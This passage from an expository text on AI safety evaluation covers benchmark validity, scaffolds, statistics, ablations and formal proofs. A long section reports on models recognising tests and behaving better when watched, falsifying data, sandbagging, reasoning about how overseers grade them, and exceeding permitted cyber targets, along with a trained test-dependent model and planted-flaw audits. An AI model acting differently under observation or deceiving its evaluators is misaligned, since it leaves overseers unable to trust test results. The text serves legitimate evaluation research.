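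*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models differently, and some of their correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with each other, and this shared method predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

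One example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks.

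Weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that one of them is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several distinct parts. A purchasing agent could resist every hostile instruction from suppliers and still order too many chairs, so a test of resistance to attack and a test of accuracy could give it different scores and both be valid. A company therefore can't substitute one safety score for another. Wang and colleagues found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. They also found some convergent evidence, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and results on a separate test of harmful requests, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge.

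Estimating these correlations reliably takes many models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge measures, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

### Safety scores and general capability

A benchmark may also measure a model's general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected several dozen models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which accounted for about 70% of the variation, gave each model one capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

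Among chat models, the correlation with general capabilities was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see both safety scores rise and present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

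Scores on other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −0.67 for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so more capable models tended to do worse. It was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text-based games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

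Later results support the warning. Desai and colleagues found that several kinds of safety benchmark correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, and that the relationship was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether agents choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. The correlation can also depend on how the same answers are scored. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and average success on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted only the safe records.

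A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model stops misreading "box of 12" as a single item, the company gets fewer unwanted orders. But the correlation makes it harder to tell what caused a higher safety score. If the company installs a better model along with a new rule checker, the model alone could account for the increase, so the engineers can credit the checker only after comparing systems that use the same model.

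### What benchmarks leave out

Construct validity is about whether a benchmark measures the property it is supposed to measure, but some properties of a deployed system have hardly any benchmarks. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks for eight properties of the interaction between a system and its user. For each property, two trained coders, neither of them an author, gave a benchmark 0 if it did not score the property, 1 if it scored it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly.

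| Property | What a benchmark would have to score | Benchmarks with 1 or 2 | Benchmarks with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification handling | Whether the system clarifies an incomplete request | 6 | 1 |
| Process steerability | Whether the user can direct how the system works | 1 | 0 |
| Verification support | Whether the user can check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Retention | Whether the system keeps track of earlier messages | 7 | 4 |
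| Grounding | Whether system and user establish a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Repair burden | Who has to notice and correct mistakes | 2 | 1 |
| Personalisation | Whether the system adapts to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
| Workflow realism | Whether rules, review and authority affect success | 11 | 1 |

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87. The coders disagreed on one score behind the finding that no benchmark assesses verification support. One coder gave partial credit to HELM, a large collection of tests, for its measures of explanation. The other argued that these measures serve researchers and not users, and the final score was 0.

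High agreement shows that the coders applied the criteria consistently, but not that these eight properties are the right ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that researchers from another tradition would choose a different list. The counts also don't describe benchmarks in general, because the team chose which ones to include.

Still, the gap matters for any architecture that relies on human approval. Before approving an order for forty chairs, the manager who reviews large purchases needs to see that someone asked for four. A benchmark that scores only the final order can't show whether the agent makes such a mistake easy to spot. Data from real users doesn't solve the problem by itself. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations, but it scores a single response to each task, so it measures little of the interaction.

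### One scaffold, three models

The scaffold experiment in the same paper tested whether these unmeasured properties depend on the software and instructions around a model. Twelve of its 15 questions left out information needed for a good answer. The three models received a plain prompt, as well as prompts that told them to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer.

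With the verification prompt, Claude received the top score for verification support on all 12 incomplete questions, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. That average was low and left plenty of room to improve, although the paper describes GPT-4o as "saturated". The planning prompt raised Claude's average for process steerability from 0 to 1.50, but Llama scored 0 on that property in all 60 of its transcripts.

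The experiment's verification prompt asks for stated assumptions and ways to check an answer, the same things the coders rewarded. Claude's improvement therefore shows that it followed the instruction, but doesn't show that real users would catch more errors. The samples are also so small that differences as large as those among Llama's four averages could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Even so, the results for Claude and GPT-4o make attribution difficult. The verification prompt raised the average score across the three models by 0.28 compared with the plain prompt, but Claude improved far more than that, GPT-4o didn't change and Llama did worse. A claim that the scaffold improves verification therefore needs to name the model. Claiming that the effect transfers to another model requires a new test on that model, because the size of the effect on one doesn't predict its size on another.

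Larger experiments on agents' capabilities found the same dependence. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 tasks for general assistants. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by about 6. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools, so scaffold design may not explain the whole gap.

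Similar totals can hide large changes on individual tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics engineering, includes a test in which two models each worked on 16 design tasks in two scaffolds with equal time limits. When GPT-6.1 Sol moved from one scaffold to the other, it submitted valid designs for 13 tasks instead of 14, but its score fell on 11 tasks and rose on four. Each model ran only once per task in each scaffold, so some of these changes are probably random.

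### What 97% of 300 tasks means

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample. If the engineers had written a different set of 300 requests of the same kind, the purchasing agent would probably have passed a slightly different number of them. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the simplest 95% interval is

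p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.97 and n = 300, this gives roughly 95% to 99%. The formula works badly for small samples and for scores close to 0% or 100%. If the agent passed all 300 tasks, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as though no failure were possible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives that include the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

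The Wilson interval runs from 94.4% to 98.4% for 291 passes out of 300, and from 98.7% to 100% for 300 out of 300. The choice of interval method matters more for smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods whose intervals are meant to contain the true pass rate 95% of the time. With 15 tasks, Wilson intervals contained it 96% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, contained it only 69% of the time.

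Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the engineers wrote 30 basic requests and made ten versions of each by changing the item or the department. An agent that fails one version will often fail the other nine. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tasks carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 89% to 99%.

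### Testing what the rule checker adds

The interval doesn't show which part of the system produced the score. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely measure how much of the gain comes from the scaffold rather than the model. For the purchasing agent, an ablation can separate the rule checker's contribution from the model's.

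The engineers run all 300 tasks twice with the same model, prompt, stock records and simulated suppliers. In one version, the checker blocks orders that break a rule, gives the reason and lets the model revise the order once. The other version has no checker, but the model gets one chance to review its own order. Both versions have the same limits on time and text. Without the self-review, the engineers would wrongly attribute the benefit of a second attempt to the checker. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a checker for customer-service agents, includes a similar self-check as a control. A simulated manager approves every order in both versions, so that human decisions don't hide the difference between them.

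The tasks must also include some that are likely to lead the model to break a rule, or removing the checker will make no difference. The engineers should include requests for goods that only unlisted suppliers sell, and report those results separately, since the share of such tasks determines how large the overall effect looks.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Passes without the checker | Fails without the checker |
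|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the checker** | 273 | 18 |
| **Fails with the checker** | 3 | 6 |

The system passes 291 tasks with the checker and 276 without it, a difference of 5 percentage points. Because the tasks are paired, the evidence comes from the 21 on which the two versions differ. The version with the checker passes 18 of these, and the version without it passes the other 3. If the checker had no effect, each of the 21 would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time (McNemar's test). The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 8 points.

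Most of the score therefore came from the model, and the checker added a modest amount. The engineers should also read the three tasks that only the version without the checker passed. Perhaps a supplier had changed its name and the approved list was out of date.

Next, the engineers repeat both runs with a newer model. It passes 291 tasks with the checker and 290 without it. The full system still scores 97%, but the checker now adds almost nothing on these tasks. It may be worth keeping anyway, because 300 tasks would probably miss a violation that happens once in 10,000 orders.

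Removing one component at a time can miss effects that depend on two components together. The block and the explanation may help only in combination, because the model needs both a reason to revise its order and information about what was wrong. A factorial experiment tests every combination of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests only eight of the 16 possible combinations of four components. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' actions against formal rules, compares agents with no guard, with a guard that only blocks, and with one that also gives feedback.

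Hong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, testing agents on three benchmarks with and without conventional programs that enforce stated rules. Without these programs, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of 50 airline-service tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. With them, Hong and colleagues reported a rate of zero for both models, but they did not measure it. The zero follows from the design, because the same checks that define a violation also block it, and it depends on those checks being correct.

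The experiment did measure whether the programs made the agents less useful. GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 36% to 48%, and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, but with only 50 tasks both increases could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks for an in-car assistant, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, which is statistically significant. The results give some evidence that rule checks can help an agent complete its tasks, and no sign that they made the agents less useful.

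### Errors that the interval does not cover

A score interval accounts for the random choice of tasks but not for scoring mistakes, which are more likely when a language model is the judge. Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad orders and rejects 2% of good ones. If the agent's true failure rate is 3%, the measured rate will be about 4.3%. If engineers reduce the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate will still be about 2.4%, mostly from false alarms, so a sixfold improvement will look less than twofold. Running more tasks narrows the interval around the measured rate without correcting this error.

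Engineers can estimate these errors by having people score a random sample of the same orders, then use the estimate to correct the reported rate. When a rule is exact, they can avoid using the judge. *LEANGUARD* counts violations of its formal rules by replaying each recorded action through them, and separately uses a model judge for requirements the rules don't cover.

Contamination occurs when a system has already seen the test. Benchmark questions and answers often appear online and end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, where models did significantly worse on new problems of a similar kind. An architecture creates other routes for contamination. If the purchasing agent keeps notes between sessions, it may store the correct orders from one test run and retrieve them in the next.

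Developers can also fit a system to a test without leaking any answers. Suppose they try 20 versions of the prompt on the same 300 tasks and keep the one that scores highest. If every version has a true pass rate of 95% and their errors are independent, the version they keep will score about 97% on average. Developers can correct for this by setting aside tasks that nobody uses during development and running the chosen version on them once.

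Adaptive testing reduces the cost of a benchmark by choosing each task according to the results so far. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that a system with ability θ passes a task is

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A task that is far too easy or too hard reveals little about a system, so the program picks tasks close to the system's estimated ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the method to six safety benchmarks, the largest with 11,435 questions.

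The savings depend on difficulty estimates from earlier systems, which may not hold for a new architecture. A rule checker could make every task about unlisted suppliers trivial while leaving requests with ambiguous quantities as hard as before. A single ability score would then describe the system badly, and a short adaptive test might skip the tasks the system fails. Security testers also use "adaptive" for attacks that they revise after studying a defence. These attacks test a defence more severely than a fixed list does, because developers can tune a defence to block every attack on the list.

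### The case for benchmarks

Despite these problems, benchmarks have some advantages over field studies. Outsiders can rerun the purchasing agent's 300 tasks and look for mistakes in the scoring. Researchers can also compare two systems on identical requests, which the staff of two companies never face. Benchmarks are also cheap, at about $80 per run by Hong and colleagues' estimate, and engineers can run one after every change to the software without risking a bad purchase.

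Some researchers would argue that only tests of bare models can scale, because every deployed system is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that this difficulty is a reason to develop better methods, and they propose standard scaffolds that laboratories would hold fixed when comparing models. These would make results easier to compare, but a company with its own rule checker would still have to test its own system.

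Benchmarks are particularly useful for refuting claims. Starace's prediction about capable models was plausible, but the benchmark results went against it. The purchasing agent's score of 97%, or nine failures in 300 tasks, could also refute the company's claim that at most 1 order in 1,000 is for something nobody wanted. At that rate, the chance of nine or more failures in 300 independent tasks is less than one in a billion. If the tasks resemble routine requests and the nine failures were unwanted orders, the claim is false.

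The company could answer that its engineers deliberately chose difficult requests, or that some failures were only late orders. Anyone with the tasks and the log can check both replies. A pass is harder to interpret, partly because the model may have recognised the test. But a single order in the simulation that got past the checker to an unlisted supplier would disprove the guarantee, provided the list was correct.

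## When a system behaves differently because it is being tested

A test result applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can change how it behaves. Suppose the purchasing agent's simulated suppliers all reply within a second, and its stock records begin on the morning of the test. A model that noticed these cues could order carefully during the test and carelessly afterwards, and the company's test results would include only the careful orders.

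*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it otherwise would have.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The most direct way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to measure performance. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The summary measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen record of a test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary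 use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest.

These figures depend on details of the method. In a separate comparison of six models, 11.25% of the variation in scores was due to which model had written the ordinary records, because every judge found some models' records more natural than others'. Questions that work well on one model can also fail on another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Even then, asking about testing may prompt a model to consider a possibility it otherwise wouldn't have, and a model could answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted.

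Evaluators can instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this for several OpenAI models. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's later figures: 27.7% for GPT-5.5, 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning effort, and 50.6% for Astra at maximum effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often showed awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

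Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the Institute's researchers asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining. The Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

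A third method looks in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads those numbers. In each of six models, the probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones at some layer, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would show any. The test prompts came from published benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the probe may have partly detected a difference in style.

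### What recognition does to a likelihood ratio

If a sound system passes a test 99% of the time and an unsound one passes 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.30, or 3.3, in favour of soundness. But if the unsound system recognises the test 90% of the time and always passes when it does, its pass rate rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 93%, and the ratio falls to 0.99 / 0.93, or about 1.06. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the system is sound would become 77% confident after a pass in the first case, but only 52% confident in the second.

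| | No recognition | Recognition 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound system's pass rate | 30% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of soundness | 3.3 | 1.06 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure, against soundness | 70 | 7 |
| Consecutive passes needed for a ratio of 20 | 3 | 48 |

A failure is therefore still informative even when a pass provides almost no evidence. The figure of 48 passes also assumes that the system recognises each test independently of the others. If the tests all share one cue, so that the unsound system recognises either all of them or none, ten consecutive passes have a ratio of about 1.005, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

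### The non-identifiability theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), later retitled *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, proves a general version of this problem. A hypothesis θ describes how a system would act in every possible situation. An evaluation E can reach only a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. The system receives a signal Z, which can be anything correlated with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. Two different hypotheses about a system's alignment are normatively indistinguishable under E if they assign the same probability to everything the evaluator could observe.

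The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the system's actions depend on Z.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on everything in H_E and disagree somewhere outside it.

It follows that no test confined to E and based on behaviour alone can determine which of those two hypotheses is true. To see why, write out the probability of a test history h under θ:

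P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz

Here oᵢ is the evaluator's i-th input, aᵢ is the system's reply, hᵢ₋₁ is everything before them, and π_θ is the probability of that reply. The evaluator's procedure fixes the inputs and the distribution of the signal, so neither depends on θ. By the third assumption, the reply probabilities are also the same under both hypotheses throughout the test. Since every factor is the same, each possible test record has the same probability under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

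The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. A system that handled every tested request well and some untested ones badly would satisfy it without recognising that it was being tested. Awareness matters because it defeats the usual remedy, which is to test on a random sample of real requests. If the system couldn't tell test requests from the rest, a low failure rate in testing would carry over to use, even though many hypotheses would still fit the results. A system that can tell them apart may fail more often in use, however well the evaluator samples the requests.

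Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in testing and 0.024% in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in testing and 48.381% in use. The paper also describes an agent that gets lost without guardrails, and the tests can't distinguish that weakness from a deliberate switch in behavior.

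In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. With the original wording, the model was right on every new prompt. With reworded instructions, it was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of its answers to these contained neither label, and all but one of the labels it produced were the evaluation label. The experiment shows that a test-dependent system can exist, but this one depended on exact phrases, and the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training creates such a system.

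Santos-Grueiro states that the theorem doesn't show that testing is useless, that benchmarks are invalid within their own range, or that a model that behaves well is deceiving anyone. A likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the prior odds, so someone with good independent reasons to trust a system can go on trusting it.

The theorem also matters more for some parts of an architecture than for others. The purchasing agent's rule checker blocks the same orders in a test as in use, because nothing it receives distinguishes the two. The language model and the purchasing manager have many more cues that could reveal a test, and the manager may read proposals more carefully during an announced trial.

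### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study on reducing covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. They trained models to reason from written principles that forbid such conduct, and the measured rate of covert actions fell sharply. The models might have become more honest or just better at noticing tests.

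In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) reported that some of the alignment training at least doubled the rate at which models mentioned being evaluated, even though the researchers had removed every example with such remarks from the training data. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, covert actions became more frequent, and when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions became less frequent. So awareness of being tested caused at least some of the good behaviour.

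It is harder to say how much awareness of testing contributed to the fall in covert action. Suppose stated awareness doubled from 10% to 20% of runs, and a model never acted covertly when it mentioned a test. If nothing else changed, the rate of covert action would fall by only a ninth, because the share of runs in which it was possible would fall from 90% to 80%. A much larger fall would need another cause, either a real change in conduct or recognition that the model doesn't mention. The editing experiments can't separate these, because they altered only the visible reasoning. Hobbhahn acknowledged that such edits may leave other effects of awareness in place.

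Later work complicated the picture. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced the same behaviour to an earlier stage in the training of OpenAI's o3. During training meant only to improve its capabilities, before any safety training, stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also measured "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario will grade or monitor the model. Alignment training did not eliminate it:

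| Test scenario | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions to avoid a consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

"Before" is a late checkpoint from capability training, and "after" is the released model. In the log scenario, the model may have learnt to act well for good reasons, or it may only have stopped writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the question scenario, more reasoning about oversight accompanied worse behaviour.

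Experiments on other models found weaker effects. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small changes in the models' answers. Across all its GPT-5 samples, Apollo Research found that the model took fewer covert actions when it said it was being tested, but differences between the test environments explained the correlation. A scenario that is easy to recognise as a test may also give the model little reason to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently, which could reconcile these results. An effect measured in o3 therefore may not occur in the purchasing agent's model.

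Awareness can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs of difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute. When the rules excluded internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, these runs are weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But it might misjudge, as models from other companies had in earlier incidents. The Institute was still investigating the effect when OpenAI published the card.

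### More realistic tests

Evaluators can try to remove the cues. For this to work, the system must be unable to detect any remaining difference that it would act on. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can then diverge:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest amount by which the probability of any kind of action differs between tests and use. I(Z; R) is the mutual information, in nats, between the signal Z and the setting R. It measures how much the cues reveal about whether the system is in a test. The formula treats tests and use as equally likely.

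Suppose the cues let the system guess its setting correctly 55% of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.005 nats, and V can be at most 10 percentage points. That bound is too loose if the company wants to show that unwanted orders stay below 1 in 1,000. Limiting the possible gap to a tenth of a percentage point would require cues so weak that the system guessed correctly only 50.05% of the time. These bounds describe the worst case, and a real system may ignore most of what it could detect, but realism alone can't provide a strong guarantee about rare failures.

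In practice, tests fall well short of that standard. Li and colleagues found that three leading models gave a subset of published benchmarks an average score above 0.83, where 1 means every answer pointed to a test. Hobbhahn said that Apollo now spends part of its development time making scenarios convincing to models, and that making them accurate doesn't always help, because models may be wrong about the date or which products exist. OpenAI's o4-mini did not accept that the successor model in one Apollo test existed, so the researchers had to change the story. Tests built from real traffic come closer, but OpenAI still found stated awareness of being tested in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from several models.

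The purchasing company can give its agent real requests by running it alongside the human buyers. There are still cues that this is a test, because the agent's orders are not sent to suppliers, so they produce no deliveries and never show up in the stock records.

### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can train a flaw into a model and check whether an audit detects it, as Marks and colleagues (2025) did with a hidden objective. The audit then has a known correct answer, which ordinary alignment tests lack.

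For example, the company could commission 20 variants of its model trained to favour one supplier on small orders, mix them with sound variants, and hire auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors detect 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, a clean audit of the real model has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, in favour of its being free of that flaw. But with only 20 flawed models, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so the ratio could be from about 3 to 34.

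All of this depends on natural flaws being no harder to detect than planted ones. The Llama demonstration gives reason to doubt this, because its switch failed as soon as the wording changed, which an audit with varied prompts would have revealed. A disposition that develops over months of training may be less sensitive to wording. Researchers can reduce the problem by planting flaws of several kinds and strengths, but they can't plant a flaw that nobody has thought of.

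### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem covers only observed behaviour. Santos-Grueiro points out that two systems could act identically in a test while passing through different internal states, and a record of those states could then tell them apart. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes the corresponding practical argument that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that examine only inputs and outputs.

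Researchers can also alter a model's internal states. Hobbhahn described an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less often and showed more misaligned behaviour, as one would expect if recognising the test had been improving its results. Hobbhahn added that questions about cause and effect remained, and suppressing a feature may change more than the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

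To use internal evidence, evaluators must know that a reading reflects the property they care about in the particular model they are testing. Donnelly and colleagues checked this for evaluation awareness. They trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each answer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the instructions announced an evaluation, so it tracked the idea of being evaluated.

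They then tried ten probes and two other families of methods that interpret activations, without giving any of them the meaning of the sign. None consistently did better than chance. The researchers consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. But those cues were mostly the format of exam questions. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but rarely on most of the safety tests. The result is therefore evidence against current detectors in general, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on a realistic alignment test.

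### Testing the training process

In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025) proposed testing the program that trains a model instead of the finished model. Researchers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and written definition of failure. They would run the whole training process in each environment, let the resulting model act there, and count the failures.

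If the environments are drawn independently from some distribution, 300 clean runs would support the claim that the process fails in fewer than 1% of environments of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for the purchasing agent's 300 clean requests. Whether the model recognizes a test matters less here, because the simulation can include the model's release as well as its evaluation. If a model behaves well until its simulated developers deploy it and badly afterwards, the researchers see both.

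The guarantee applies to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have been drawn from the same distribution as the simulations. Kalai acknowledged this difficulty, along with the danger of simulations that are too simple, and said that no paper yet set out the proposal. Cost makes the assumption harder to meet, because 300 runs require training 300 models, and affordable simulations would probably use small ones. Heidari and colleagues note that evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size, so a process could succeed in every simulation with small models and still produce a test-aware model at full scale.

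## Formal verification: what a proof about an AI system covers

Tests show how a system behaved on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property, and the proof can cover every possible input.

Formal verification needs four things. A formal model describes in mathematical terms how the system can behave. A specification states precisely the property the system should have. A proof derives the specification from the model in small logical steps. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

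Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Proving properties of real software used to take experts years, which made formal verification impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, but they do have to trust the checker, the hardware it runs on, and the match between the formal model and the real system. These are part of the trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and assumptions that a proof relies on but does not establish, and any of them can contain a mistake.

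### A proof about the purchasing agent

Suppose the company wants to prove that no order above €20,000 ever reaches a supplier. The formal model needs only two statements:

1. An order reaches a supplier only if the rule checker passes it.
2. The rule checker passes an order only if its total is at most €20,000.

If an order has reached a supplier, the first statement implies that the rule checker passed it. The second then implies that its total is at most €20,000. This argument applies to every order that reaches a supplier.

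This specification still allows the split purchase described earlier, with its five orders of €4,800. The company can close that gap by limiting what the agent spends on each request. The rule checker now keeps a running total T for every request, starting at zero. When the model proposes an order costing c, the checker passes it only if

T + c ≤ 20,000

and then adds c to T. The proof is by induction. Before the first order, T is zero, which is within the limit. If T is within the limit after some number of orders, then the next order is either blocked, leaving T unchanged, or passed, in which case the new total also meets the limit. So T never exceeds €20,000, however many orders the model proposes. In the example, the first four orders bring the total to €19,200, and the checker blocks the fifth.

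The formal model now also includes the assumptions that the checker handles orders one at a time and that ordinary software, not the language model, labels each order with the correct request.

### What the proof leaves out

Neither proof refers to the language model, so both would still hold if the company replaced it with a program that picked items from the catalogue at random. They therefore can't establish anything that distinguishes a good buyer from a random one. For example, they don't rule out the order for forty chairs instead of four, because that order meets the specification.

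A checker that blocked every order would also satisfy this specification. Computer scientists call this kind of specification a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "The laboratory eventually gets its freezer" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, and it needs a separate proof. For the purchasing agent, that proof would need assumptions about the manager and the suppliers.

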